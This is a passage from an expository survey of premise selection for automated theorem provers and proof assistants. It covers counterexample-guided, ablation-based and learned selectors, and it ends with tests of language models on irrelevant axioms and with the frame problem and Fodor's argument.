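They then gave Vampire's selections to the prover E, with 300 seconds for each problem. E failed on 703 of the small problems, and in 92% of these failures the selection contained no known sufficient set. It failed on 468 of the large problems, but only 34% of those selections lacked a known sufficient set. In the other 309 cases, E had all the axioms it needed but still found no proof. So when there are few axioms to choose from, a failure usually means that a necessary axiom is missing, while with thousands it more often means that there were too many axioms or too little time. These figures somewhat overstate how often an axiom was missing, because E solved 24 problems with selections that had scored 0, using proofs nobody had recorded. All the problems were known theorems, so the goal always followed from the full set of axioms. A reasoner with a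 new goal doesn't know whether it follows from her axioms, and she can't calculate the precision of her selection.

### Letting a counterexample choose the next axiom

Pudlák, in *Semantic Selection of Premisses for Automated Theorem Proving*, uses counterexamples to decide what to add. If a set of axioms is sufficient for a goal, then in any world where the goal is false, at least one axiom in the set must be false too. A counterexample to the present selection therefore makes at least one axiom false in every sufficient set, and the reasoner can look for her next axiom among the false ones. Logicians call a world in which certain sentences are all true a model of those sentences. Starting with no axioms selected, the method works as follows:

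1. Look for a model of the selected axioms and the negated goal.
2. If there is none, the selected axioms are sufficient, so stop.
3. If there is one and every axiom in the knowledge base is true in it, the goal does not follow from the knowledge base, so stop.
4. Otherwise, select an axiom that is false in the model and return to step 1.

In the cellar example, the simplest model of "not WetCellar" makes all eight symbols false. That model makes the six conditional axioms true and A3, A5 and A8 false. Suppose the owner selects A5. In the next model, BurstPipe is true and every other symbol is false, which makes A3, A4 and A8 false. If she then selects A4, no model satisfies A4, A5 and "not WetCellar" together, so {A4, A5} is sufficient to prove WetCellar.

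Now suppose the plumber has not written and the day is dry, so she has neither A3 nor A5. Only A8 is false in the first model, so she selects it. Only A9 is false in the second, so she selects that too. The third model makes Tuesday and Market true and everything else, including WetCellar, false. All seven of her axioms are true in this model, so she knows, after selecting only two, that no selection from them will yield WetCellar.

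The method also leaves out some useless axioms. If the owner had the rule WetCellar→DampBoxes, she could never select it, because it is true whenever the cellar is dry. But among her original nine axioms, A8 was just as eligible as A5 in the first round. If she chooses badly each time, she can select seven of the nine and still lack a sufficient set. She therefore needs a way to order the eligible axioms, such as by the symbol scores that other selection methods use.

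A better choice of model would help too. At least two of the nine axioms must be false whenever the cellar is dry, one from each route. If she looks for a model with no more than two false axioms, A8 will be true in it, so she can't select A8. Pudlák recommends looking for models that make many axioms true, but the model finder then has to take account of axioms the reasoner has not selected, which can make the search harder.

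### When there is neither a proof nor a model

The prover and the model finder can both run out of time. Pudlák's program therefore records every model it finds and every set of axioms on which it gets no answer. It then looks for an untried set that contains, for each recorded model, at least one axiom false in that model.

Choosing the smallest such set is NP-complete, so the program uses a greedy method. It repeatedly picks the axiom that is false in the most models not yet ruled out, with a weight against axioms that the model finders handle badly. It can also correct earlier mistakes. Suppose the owner began with A8 and then found the model in which only Tuesday is true. A5 is false in both models so far, while A8 is false only in the first, so the program drops A8 and tries A5 alone.

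Pudlák tested the program on 121 Mizar problems that E had found hard. It solved 31 of them, whereas E on its own solved 15, and only six problems were solved by both. The program could run several processes at once, so the comparison slightly favors it. Its final proofs nearly always took under a second. In one case it took 1,728 seconds and 2,140 failed attempts to find the right 17 premises out of 38, and E then proved the goal from them in 0.26 seconds.

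Very short time limits worked best. The program gave the prover and the model finders only 1.2 seconds per attempt, because if the model finders did not find a model within a few seconds, they usually never found one. The method did poorly with hundreds of premises because it had to build too many models. It solved no problem with more than 96 premises, and five of the nine problems that only E solved had more than 140.

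Geoff Sutcliffe and Yury Puzis built the same idea into SRASS, which orders the axioms by a syntactic relevance score. If it can't find a model, it looks for an axiom that could be false while the selected axioms and the negated goal are true. If that fails too, it takes the highest-ranked axiom left. In *SRASS*, Sutcliffe reports a test on 76 problems that E could not solve in 20 seconds. With 600 seconds, SRASS solved 65 and E solved 25. Without the relevance ordering, SRASS solved only 42, so both the models and the ordering helped.

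SRASS also did better than E on 252 Mizar problems. It solved 171 to E's 141 when each problem came with a small set of axioms, and 127 to E's 91 when each came with a large set. On three other collections, totaling 183 problems, it had no clear advantage over a version of E that prints its proofs.

### Removing axioms and moving the cut-off

A reasoner who suspects that she has too many axioms can leave some out and try again. According to *Axiom Reduction*, a page from TPTP, the project behind a standard library of test problems, a program called RedAx does this systematically by removing combinations of axioms and passing each reduced problem to a prover. It tries removing small combinations before large ones, and long axioms before short ones.

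TPTP's *Implementation and Results* describes a test on 60 problems that the prover SPASS had failed to solve in ten minutes. With an hour per problem, SPASS solved 7, and RedAx, which ran SPASS for at most a minute at a time, solved 14. On 73 of the hardest problems in set theory and geometry, the prover Vampire solved none, and RedAx, using Vampire, solved 4.

These problems were mostly small, and removing one or two axioms was often enough. In TPTP's results for individual problems, SPASS failed to solve a set-theory problem with six axioms in an hour, but RedAx solved it in about four minutes using five of them. A geometry problem took SPASS 2,246 seconds with 16 axioms and RedAx 174 seconds with 15.

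RedAx cannot work this way on a large knowledge base. If every attempt takes the full minute, an hour allows 60 attempts. That is enough to remove each of 16 axioms in turn and then about a third of the possible pairs, but too few to remove each of 100 axioms even once. TPTP's *Conclusion* calls the program's choice of what to remove "quite stupid", which is fair, since an axiom's length has little to do with whether it is needed to prove the goal.

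If the reasoner has a relevance ranking, she can instead change how many of the top-ranked axioms she uses. Many selection methods take only the top of the ranking, so they fail when a single necessary axiom has a low rank. Roederer, Puzis and Sutcliffe's system Divvy (*Divvy*, 2009) first tries the top half of the ranked axioms. If the prover finds a counterexample, Divvy adds axioms. If the prover times out, Divvy tries the top quarter, then the top three quarters, and so on (TPTP, *The Divvy ATP Meta-system*).

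Suppose there are 64 ranked axioms, the proof needs the one ranked 40th, and the prover can handle at most 50. Only a selection of the top 40 to 50 will work. The top 32 fail because they lack the 40th axiom, as do the top 16, but the top 48 succeed. If the attempt with 32 had ended in a counterexample, Divvy could have skipped the top 16, because a conjecture that doesn't follow from a set of axioms can't follow from only some of them.

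Divvy has to search in both directions after a timeout, so it is slower than an ordinary binary search, where each answer rules out half of the possibilities. TPTP's *Binary Search* describes trying fewer axioms after a timeout as optimistic and trying more as pessimistic. Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest trying more axioms when the knowledge base is small and fewer when it is large. But if the prover in the example could handle only 39 axioms, no cut-off would work, and the reasoner would need a different ranking.

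### Dividing time among several selections

A reasoner who can't tell in advance which selection will work can also divide her time among several. If she gives each of k selections an equal share of her time, she needs at most about k times as long as the best of them would have needed alone. That delay is modest compared with spending all her time on a bad selection, which might never yield a proof.

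Different rankings also succeed on different problems. TPTP's *APRILS* compares two axiom-ranking programs on 1,337 problems with known proofs. One ranked the needed axioms better in 49% of cases and the other in 28%, so a reasoner who used only the better program would often have the worse ranking.

To decide which selections to spend time on, the reasoner needs to estimate how likely each is to work. TPTP's *Probabilistic Ordering* treats an axiom's relevance as the probability that the proof needs it. It scores a selection by multiplying together the relevance of each axiom included and one minus the relevance of each axiom left out. If an attempt ends early, the program recalculates how much time the others are allowed.

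The formula treats axioms as independent, although they often work only in combination. Suppose the owner thinks that the proof is equally likely to involve the pipe or the gutter, and is sure that it won't use any of A6 to A9. Each of A1 to A5 then has a relevance of 1/2. The selections {A4, A5} and {A1, A4} both score 1/32, even though {A1, A4} proves nothing about the cellar. The scores would be more useful if they reflected which axioms tend to appear together in proofs.

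### Keeping a question open

Sometimes the missing axiom isn't in the knowledge base. The owner may ask about her cellar before the plumber writes. She could ask again whenever she learns something, but that would repeat the same work each time. *The 'Ah Ha!' Moment* (Schlegel and Shapiro, 2014) describes focused reasoning, in which a program resumes a stalled inference as soon as relevant information arrives.

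Their program stores sentences as points in a graph and connects related sentences by channels. When someone asks a question, the program works backwards from it and opens the channels that could carry an answer. If it finds no answer, it leaves them open, so that a new fact can later pass through them and the program can draw the conclusion without anyone repeating the question.

Suppose the owner has the six conditional axioms but no facts, and asks whether her cellar is wet. The program opens channels back from WetCellar to BurstPipe, and through FullGutter to Rain. If she then adds A8, nothing happens, because no open channel starts from Tuesday. If she next adds A5, the program immediately derives WetCellar. If she adds A3 instead of A5, it derives FullGutter and WetCellar but not Umbrella.

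Conversely, the owner can ask the program to draw conclusions from A5 before she knows any rule about burst pipes, and it will derive WetCellar when she adds A4. In a third form of the method, when a fact reaches a rule that the program has not yet accepted, the program works backwards to try to establish the rule.

Schlegel and Shapiro say that checking whether to resume takes very little computation, but they illustrate the method with small examples and don't measure it on a large knowledge base. In a large knowledge base, working backwards from a question could open a huge number of channels, as when Cyc went from birthday parties to photon absorption. Focused reasoning doesn't help a reasoner who already has all the axioms she needs but ran out of time.

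### When to give up

The best reason to give up is a counterexample that makes every axiom in the knowledge base true. The owner should keep it, because she can also use it to tell which new facts would require her to reconsider. In the example with neither A3 nor A5, her final model had a market on a dry Tuesday and an intact pipe. If she learns something that is true in that model, such as that the pipe has not burst, WetCellar still does not follow, so she needs to reconsider only when she learns something that is false in it, such as A3 or A5.

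Without such a model, a rule for giving up has to be based on how often further effort has succeeded in similar cases. In the RedAx test, SPASS solved none of the 60 problems in ten minutes but seven in an hour, so always giving up after ten minutes would have missed about 12% of the problems. But RedAx solved twice as many by spending the hour on reduced versions of the problems, so a long failure is a better reason to change the selection than to abandon the goal. RedAx missed one problem that SPASS solved in about half an hour with all the axioms, so it is worth keeping some time for the original selection.

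A reasoner with several goals can put one aside without abandoning it. Pudlák's program gives each goal a priority that rises with the number of recorded models in which the goal is true, on the assumption that such goals are easier to prove. Each failed attempt lowers the priority, so the program moves on to other goals and may come back later. It saves its models and failed attempts so that it doesn't have to start again, and a model found for one goal can help it select axioms for another. But the priority doesn't reflect how much each answer matters, which a reasoner would also have to weigh against the effort of more thought.

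## Can a reasoner learn which premises to use?

Pudlák's program saves its failed attempts. A reasoner can also save its successful proofs. MePo ranked the two security-protocol lemmas very low, but a method that learned from past proofs could rank them near the top.

A method that learns which premises to use starts from past theorems, each paired with the premises its proof used. It describes every theorem by a list of features, such as the symbols in it, and uses the pairs to estimate how useful each premise is for theorems with given features. Given a new goal, it identifies the goal's features, scores every available premise, and passes the highest-scoring ones to the prover. Most of the computation happens in advance, which suits a reasoner who has little time once a question comes up.

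### A nearest-neighbour example

The simplest way to learn from the pairs is to find the past theorems most like the new goal and suggest the premises their proofs used. Suppose the owner of the cellar has notes on four earlier days. Her six conditional axioms stay the same every day but the facts change, so she wants to learn which of the six to select. The features of a question are the symbol she asked about and the facts she knew that day. Today she asks about WetCellar, and her facts are Rain, BurstPipe and Tuesday.

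| Day | Question | Facts | Rules her proof used | Similarity to today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WetCellar | BurstPipe | A4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | WetCellar | Rain | A1, A2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | SlowWalk | Rain, Tuesday | A6, A7 | 2/5 |
| 4 | Market | Tuesday | A9 | 1/5 |

The last column gives the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features that two questions share divided by the number that occur in either. Day 3 shares Rain and Tuesday with today, and five features occur on at least one of the two days, so the similarity is 2/5.

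Each rule's score is the total similarity of the consulted days that used it. If the owner consults the two nearest days, A1, A2 and A4 score 1/2 and the other rules score 0. With today's facts, these three rules let her derive WetCellar by either route. If she consults a third day, A6 and A7 score 2/5, only because it was also raining that day and she also knew it was Tuesday. She could make day 3 count less by giving the symbol in the question more weight than the facts.

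This method ignores what the rules contain. SInE stopped selecting A1 when the owner learned two more facts about full gutters, but nearest neighbours would still suggest it because it helped on day 2. The method as described also can never suggest a rule that no past proof used.

Josef Urban's MaLARea, an early system from 2007, alternated between proving and learning. It ran provers on a large collection of theorems, learned from the proofs they found, and used what it learned to select axioms for the remaining theorems. Cezary Kaliszyk and Urban later applied learned selection to Flyspeck, the library behind Thomas Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres. In 2014 they reported that their system could automatically prove 39% of Flyspeck's 14,185 theorems, in 30 seconds each on a workstation with 14 processors. MaSh, the learned filter that Isabelle combines with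 MePo by default, dates from 2013.

### Learning from the text of a statement

Newer methods replace hand-picked features with an encoder, a neural network that turns a statement's text into a vector (a list of numbers). If training goes well, the vector for a goal points in nearly the same direction as the vectors for the premises that help prove it.

*Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes LeanPremise, which selects premises for a hammer. A hammer is a tool that selects premises for a goal, translates them for an outside prover, and turns any proof the prover finds into one that the proof assistant can check. LeanPremise encodes the proof state (the goal and its local assumptions) as a vector and compares it with the vector for every premise available at that point in the library. Each premise's score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,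 which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

Zhu and colleagues took their training data from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. They extracted 469,965 proof states from the proofs of 206,005 theorems. On average, 12.45 premises out of a pool of about 265,000 counted as relevant to a state. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Take 256 pairs, each consisting of a proof state and one premise from the theorem's proof.
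2. For each pair, add three randomly chosen premises that the proof did not use. The batch now contains 1,024 premises.
3. For each state s and its correct premise p, calculate the fraction e^(sim(s, p)/τ) / (e^(sim(s, p)/τ) + Σ e^(sim(s, q)/τ)). Here sim is the cosine score, τ is 0.05, and the sum runs over every premise q in the batch that the proof of s did not use.
4. Adjust the encoder to bring these fractions closer to 1.

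Suppose the state is the question about WetCellar, the correct premise is A4, and the only wrong premises in the batch are A7 and A9. If all three score the same, the fraction is 1/3. If A4 scores 0.8, A7 0.7 and A9 0.6, the fraction is about 0.87. Because τ is small, a lead of 0.1 makes A4's term more than seven times as large as A7's. The encoder can raise the fraction by moving the question closer to A4 or further from the others.

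Masking leaves out of the sum any premises that the same proof used. For example, the owner's proof through the pipe uses both A4 and A5. If another pair in the batch included A5, training without masking would push A5 away from a question it helps to answer.

In the complete hammer, LeanPremise supplies 16 premises to Zipperposition, an outside prover, and 32 to Aesop, a search program within Lean that tries to apply premises directly. Zhu and colleagues chose these numbers using one set of 500 Mathlib theorems and tested the hammer on another 500, none of which they had used for training. For comparison, they ran MePo and a retrained ReProver, an earlier neural selector that looks for premises for the next step of a proof.

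| Source of the premises | Share of the recorded proof's premises in the top 32 | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16.9% |
| ReProver | 38.7% | 12.0% |
| MePo | 42.1% | 26.3% |
| LeanPremise | 72.7% | 30.1% |
| The recorded proof | 100% | 41.0% |

Zhu and colleagues also tried four versions of the hammer on each theorem and counted it as proved if any version succeeded. By this count, the hammer proved 33.3% of the theorems with LeanPremise and 27.5% with MePo, a relative gain of 21%. This is a modest advantage over a filter that has no training. Each method also succeeds on some theorems where the other fails. With the hammer's standard settings, 35.9% of the theorems had a proof with one selection or the other. A reasoner with time for two attempts would do better to use both methods than LeanPremise alone.

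The hammer proved fewer theorems with ReProver's premises than with no premises. Unhelpful premises can slow a prover down more than helpful ones speed it up. Selection is only part of the problem, because the hammer failed on 59% of the theorems even when it received the premises from the recorded proof. Zhu and colleagues attribute some failures to features of Lean that the translation does not handle, and others to kinds of reasoning that the provers don't support, such as induction.

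LeanPremise needs little computing power. Its largest version has 82 million parameters, far fewer than a modern chatbot, and selecting premises from Mathlib usually takes about a second on a server without a graphics processor.

### One recorded proof among many

A recorded proof contains one sufficient set of premises, but a goal may have several. On a day when it rains and the pipe bursts, the owner might write down only the proof that uses the burst pipe. A learning program would then treat A4 and A5 as right answers and A1, A2 and A3 as wrong ones. Masking doesn't prevent this, because it protects only the premises in the recorded proof. A recorded proof may also include premises that the goal doesn't need, if some of its steps were unnecessary.

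A "wrong" premise chosen at random from 265,000 will seldom belong to some other good proof. The labels probably do more harm when researchers use them to measure success, usually by recall, which is the share of the recorded premises that a method selects. If the recorded premises are A4 and A5, selecting {A1, A2, A3} gives a recall of 0 even though that set is sufficient, while selecting {A4} gives 50% even though A4 alone proves nothing about the cellar.

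Zhu and colleagues' results confirm that recall is a poor guide to how many theorems a prover will prove. ReProver's recall was only slightly below MePo's, but the hammer proved less than half as many theorems with ReProver's premises as with MePo's. When they trained LeanPremise without the randomly chosen wrong premises, its recall in the top 32 fell from 71.9% to 59.5% on the theorems they used for tuning, while the hammer's success rate fell only from 34.6% to 33.0%.

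One version of the hammer gives premises only to Aesop. It proved 28.9% of the test theorems with premises from either LeanPremise or MePo, and 27.7% with the premises from the recorded proofs. The two methods must therefore sometimes have found usable premises that the recorded proof did not contain, or left out ones that hindered Aesop. The comparison is slightly unfair because the hammer had two attempts at each theorem with the selected premises and only one with the recorded premises, but it shows that the recorded premises are not an upper limit on what a selector can achieve.

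It isn't obvious which premises count as "used" in a proof. ReProver's training data list the premises that a person named in the next step. LeanPremise's data list those in the whole proof, including ones that Lean's automatic commands brought in without the author naming them. Zhu and colleagues removed 479 basic theorems of logic, which are technically relevant to many goals but never help the hammer. In their preliminary tests, pairing an intermediate state with every premise in the theorem's proof worked better than pairing it with only those used to finish from that state. This is surprising, because the longer list includes premises that the reasoner no longer needs. Perhaps premises from elsewhere in a proof tend to be good substitutes for the ones its author chose.

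These problems make it hard to interpret results that consist only of retrieval measures. In *Combining Textual and Structural Information for Premise Selection in Lean*, Petrovčič, Narváez and Todorovski (2025) added information about the links between statements to ReProver's text vectors. They built a graph with links to each premise from the statements it refers to, and to each proof state from the premises mentioned in its goal and assumptions. A neural network starts with ReProver's vector for a premise and updates it twice, each time mixing in the vectors of the statements the premise refers to. The vector for a theorem about the greatest common divisor of two polynomials would therefore partly reflect the definitions of a polynomial and of a common divisor.

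Compared with ReProver, the share of correct premises in the top ten rose from 39.6% to 50.3%, and two other measures of ranking improved by 26% and 36%. But when Petrovčič and colleagues removed the links among premises, or those between premises and proof states, the results mostly stayed the same or improved slightly. They acknowledge that the graph may not be responsible for the gain. It might instead come from their training objective, or from using every other premise in the library as a wrong answer, whereas ReProver uses only a sample. The ablation of LeanPremise makes the second explanation plausible, since wrong answers mattered a good deal to recall there. Petrovčič and colleagues did not test whether a prover could prove more theorems with their selections.

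### Premises with no history

A new lemma appears in no past proof, so a method that learns only from past use has no data about it. If the owner stores the lemma Rain→WetCellar today, nearest neighbours will give it a score of 0 tomorrow. A system that learns from its own proofs can also keep overlooking an axiom, because an axiom it never selects can't appear in those proofs, and so the system gets no evidence for selecting it.

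An encoder partly solves this problem, because it can compute a vector for any statement given to it. LeanPremise collects the lemmas a user has defined, encodes the new ones, and ranks them with the rest. Zhu and colleagues tested it on theorems from six Lean projects outside Mathlib, which rely partly on lemmas missing from its training data. On average, the hammer proved 20.7% of the theorems with LeanPremise's selections, 14.9% with no premises, and 26.1% with the premises from the recorded proofs. Its success rate with LeanPremise was therefore 79% of its rate with the recorded premises, compared with 73% on Mathlib.

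The results vary widely between projects, though. With LeanPremise, the hammer's success rate rose from 6% to 24% in Seymour but stayed at 38% in Foundation. An encoder can match a new lemma to similar ones that have been useful, but the lemma's text does not show whether people will come to rely on it in dozens of proofs.

### Similar statements and useful ones

A text encoder finds statements that resemble the goal, but a premise that helps prove the goal may not resemble it. *LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of proving that (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) is irreducible for every prime p, meaning that it is not a product of simpler polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The textbook proof makes a substitution and applies a test called Eisenstein's criterion. In Lean, a shorter proof is possible because the quotient is a cyclotomic polynomial, and Mathlib already has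 a theorem that all cyclotomic polynomials are irreducible. The goal doesn't mention cyclotomic polynomials, so someone has to think of the strategy before the theorem looks relevant. The shorter proof also needs two other lemmas from different parts of the library.

*TheoremGraph* (Kurgan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the premises a proof needs are often not the statements most similar to its goal. Kurgan and colleagues collected 11.7 million theorems and similar statements from mathematics papers, along with 388,105 entries from Lean projects, and recorded which statements depend on which. A language model summarised each statement in a sentence, and an encoder turned the summaries into vectors. On a test with Mathlib premises, the 100 entries most similar to a goal contained only 16% of the premises needed to prove it. The share rose to 54% when Kurgan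 and colleagues used the recorded dependencies to train a component that adjusts the goal's vector.

They also made the opposite change. To help people find a theorem from a description of it, they added names and formal signatures to the text and had a model rephrase each query, among other adjustments. The right entry then appeared in the top ten for up to 78% of queries, compared with 59% before. But when they used the tuned settings to find the premises of a proof, the share of required premises in the top ten fell from 22% to 17%. Learning to find statements that mean the same thing may therefore make a reasoner worse at finding statements that can be used together in a proof.

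Gao and colleagues try to supply the missing strategy. LeanSearch v2 has an ordinary search mode and a reasoning mode, which finds premises for a whole proof:

1. A language model sketches a proof of the goal in plain words, without naming any lemmas.
2. The ordinary search looks for a library result to support each step of the sketch.
3. Another model discards the results that are no use for the step, even if that leaves none.
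4. The first model judges whether the library can support the sketch as a whole. If not, it explains which steps failed and writes a new sketch, up to three times.

The owner could use the same method on her cellar. She might first think that water came in through a window, find no rule about windows, and then try the pipe. Pudlák's program and SRASS similarly revise a selection after a failure, but the owner would find the gap before running a prover, by looking for support for her plan.

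To test the system, Gao and colleagues collected 69 theorems from recent contributions to Mathlib. To allow for alternative proofs, they grouped premises that are interchangeable at a given step, with about three groups per theorem on average. For some theorems, experts also listed the premises of completely different proofs. LeanSearch v2's top ten results included a member of 46.1% of the groups, compared with 38.0% for the best rival that also reasons about its queries.

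Selectors trained on proof states did far worse. LeanPremise found 4.8% of the groups, although on ordinary Mathlib theorems it had placed 63.5% of recorded premises in its top 16. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is because such selectors select premises that advance the current state of a proof, while the test required finding the main results behind a whole argument. LeanPremise also received only the formal goal, whereas LeanSearch v2 received an informal description too.

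A prover usually needs all the groups on a route, so the share of theorems with a complete set matters more than the share of groups found. LeanSearch v2's top ten results covered a complete route for 30% of the theorems, and its top fifty did so for 43%. Even with a language model planning the proof, most selections were missing at least one group from every known route.

### Do language-model provers still need a selector?

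A language model that writes proofs was trained on a great deal of mathematics and may be able to supply the premises it needs from that training. Gao and colleagues tested whether a separate selector still helps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a proof, received Lean's error messages if the proof failed, and tried again for up to eight rounds. The researchers changed only the source of the premises.

On 100 graduate-level algebra problems, the model solved 4 without searching the library, 7 with a selector that works from the proof state, 14 with LeanSearch v2's ordinary search, and 20 with its reasoning mode. On 50 of the Mathlib theorems, the reasoning mode raised the number solved from 2 to 7. Some of the reasoning mode's gain may come from extra planning, because it also calls Sonnet 4.5 to sketch proofs. But the ordinary search does no such planning and still more than tripled the number of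 algebra problems solved, so a selector clearly helped this model with this simple procedure.

Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and newer models are much stronger, so the same gain may not appear with them. Gao and colleagues note that capable proving agents can make up for a weak search tool by rephrasing their queries several times, or avoid searching by proving the lemmas they need. They did not test LeanSearch v2 inside such an agent. They argue that good retrieval would still lead to shorter proofs, which seems right for a reasoner with limited time. An agent that re-proves an existing lemma replaces a search with a longer derivation, and one that keeps rephrasing its queries is still selecting premises, but without a separate program to do it.

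Kurgan and colleagues ran a small experiment in which a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, translated mathematical statements from English into Lean without proving them. They used 24 theorems that had just been added to Mathlib and let the model search only the previous version, so it could not look up the answers. Sonnet 4.6 got 5 right unaided, 6 when it could search the library's list of entries by keyword, and 8 when it received the top results from TheoremGraph. With both kinds of help it also got 8, but it wrote 37,000 tokens (word fragments) instead of 14,000 and made 188 tool calls instead of 68.

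Three extra successes out of 24 could easily be luck. The saving in effort is more persuasive, and it came from a fairly poor selection, since the top 15 results contained only 16% of the entries the statements depended on. The experiment also shows that passing Lean's basic checks is weak evidence that a statement is correct. Lean accepted 22 of the unaided model's statements as well formed, but 17 of them did not state the intended theorem.

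### Do language models ignore irrelevant axioms?

Language models can now read very long texts, so a reasoner might skip selection and give a model her whole knowledge base. This would be sensible if the model ignored irrelevant facts. *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?* (Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do this on school arithmetic problems.

They treat each problem as a logic program from which a computer can derive the answer. For example, the axioms might be that Ryan has five cats and that Eleanor has three more cats than Ryan. The computer can then use a rule about comparisons to derive that Eleanor has eight. We can picture the possible derivations as a network of routes from the axioms to the goal, where the most efficient proof is the shortest route. In the owner's knowledge base, that route runs directly from A4 and A5 to WetCellar. If the owner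 applied modus ponens wherever she could, four of her five conclusions would be unnecessary.

To measure how a language model reasons, Opedal and colleagues attach a set of English sentences to each statement in the program, then match the sentences in the model's answer with steps in the formal derivation. This lets them tell whether a long answer contains unnecessary inferences or merely uses a lot of words to express the necessary ones. Other researchers often measure efficiency by counting tokens, which doesn't distinguish between the two.

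They generated new problems, so the models could not have memorised the solutions, and made sure that each had a single smallest set of axioms sufficient for the answer. They then added irrelevant axioms in three amounts:

- one irrelevant axiom
- one group of irrelevant axioms that lead to a conclusion of their own
- three such groups

Earlier tests had mostly added a single irrelevant statement. Groups of irrelevant axioms are harder to ignore because the model can reason from them correctly without getting closer to the answer, just as the owner can reason from the rain to her umbrella and then to her slow walk. Opedal and colleagues also varied how much the additions resembled the question. For a question about how many telescopes Bernhard has, an irrelevant axiom might concern Bernhard's binoculars or his student's telescopes.

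Longer problems may be harder even when every axiom is necessary, so each set of problems with irrelevant axioms had a control set of equally long problems without any. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with control results in brackets.

| Model | Original problems | One irrelevant axiom (control) | One group (control) | Three groups (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0 | 60.8 (54.0) | 52.6 (58.6) | 41.0 (52.4) |
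| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.8 | 43.4 (48.4) | 35.6 (40.2) | 23.5 (30.6) |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 62.2 (76.2) | 58.7 (72.2) | 50.1 (65.4) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4 | 98.2 (98.4) | 98.0 (98.6) | 97.6 (98.6) |

With three irrelevant groups, the three smaller models lost between 13 and 29 percentage points compared with the original problems. They also did between 7 and 15 points worse than on the controls, so length alone does not explain the loss. However, Llama did better with one irrelevant axiom than on the control problems. QwQ, oddly, did better on every set of controls than on the shorter originals.

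DeepSeek-R1, by far the largest of the four, lost less than two points at worst. Its results with irrelevant axioms were at most one point below the controls, which is within the margin of error. All four models came out in 2024 or early 2025, so the low scores of the smaller ones are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. R1 was already good enough at these problems that a loss of accuracy would have been hard to detect.

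A reasoner can reach a correct answer and still waste many steps. The models usually found the intermediate results they needed, but in problems where about half of the axioms were irrelevant, about half of the statements they derived were irrelevant too. A reasoner who drew conclusions from every axiom would waste a similar share of her steps.

The models wasted the most steps when the irrelevant axioms mentioned the same person or the same kind of object as the question. Opedal and colleagues take this as a sign that the models partly search by overlap with the question, which is often a useful heuristic. MePo selects axioms in roughly the same way, and overlap can mislead it too. In a short arithmetic problem, the extra steps add little work. With three million axioms, a reasoner that followed up every irrelevant one would never finish, so R1's high accuracy here does not show that it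 could do without a selector on a large knowledge base.

*Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) tests models on selecting axioms explicitly. OWL is a standard language for ontologies, and a justification, in that field, is a minimal set of axioms sufficient for a conclusion. In one task, the researchers remove some of the axioms that a given conclusion depends on, and a model has to pick out the remaining axioms that belong to at least one of its justifications. As they removed more, the average Jaccard similarity between the models' choices and the correct remaining axioms fell by up to 38%. An axiom is apparently harder to recognise as relevant when the others needed alongside it are missing. A reasoner who repairs an inadequate selection one axiom at a time is in the same position, because she has to judge whether A4 would help before she has thought of A5.

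## Can relevance be judged without looking at everything one knows?

Selecting axioms should spare the owner of the cellar from thinking about most of what she knows. But she apparently has to consider the rule about the market before she can leave it out as irrelevant. If judging an axiom takes as long as reasoning from it, selecting axioms saves her no time.

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) made this difficulty famous with a story about three robots. Each has to rescue its spare battery from a room where a time bomb will soon go off. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon. The first robot knows this, but it pulls the wagon out without inferring that the bomb will come too. The designers make the second robot deduce the side effects of its plans, and it has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb explodes. The third robot can distinguish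 relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but it is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

Dennett calls this the frame problem, a name that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had introduced in 1969 for a narrower problem. Anyone who describes actions in standard logic has to state what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. One axiom might state that moving an object doesn't change its color, and another that picking it up doesn't either. A robot with 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties to track could need 100,000 such axioms. Logicians more or less solved this narrow problem in the 1990s with better notation and non-monotonic rules, according to *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (Shanahan and Baars, 2005). The broader problem of finding the few facts that matter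 without sifting through the rest is still open.

More accurate beliefs would not have saved the robots. Dennett imagines the second one knowing the probability of every effect of its action, including 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It would still have to find the fact about the bomb among all the others in time.

Adding axioms about relevance doesn't help either. Dennett cites Marvin Minsky's point that in a monotonic logic a new axiom can only permit more conclusions. If the owner adds "the day of the week is irrelevant to the cellar", she can still derive Market from A8 and A9, and she has one more sentence to reason from. Dennett concludes that designers need a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows".

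SInE does this in a simple way. After building its index, it can select axioms for the question about the cellar without examining A9 again. Shanahan and Baars call the design of Dennett's third robot absurd because it works through a long list one item at a time, and they are right that nobody has to build a reasoner like that. But an index helps only if something about a fact, such as its symbols, is a sign of when it will matter that can be used in advance. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no such sign could be good enough.

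### Fodor's argument

Fodor helped to found the computational theory of mind, on which thinking consists of computations over sentence-like representations. He nevertheless came to believe that the theory could not explain general reasoning and planning. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, discuss the arguments in his books of 1983 and 2000. Put together, they run roughly as follows:

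1. Any belief may turn out to bear on any other. Fodor calls reasoning with this feature isotropic.
2. Some properties that guide reasoning depend on a whole set of beliefs. Fodor calls these Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. For example, the belief that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago, but not a plan to fly there.
3. A computation responds only to the form of the representations it operates on, and a sentence has the same form whatever else the reasoner believes.
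4. A computation over a few beliefs therefore cannot detect the properties in step 2, or establish that the beliefs it left out do not matter.
5. A computation over all of a person's beliefs would take far too long, even if she only wanted to know whether the clouds meant that she should take an umbrella.
6. People reason sensibly within seconds, so their general reasoning is not computation of this kind.

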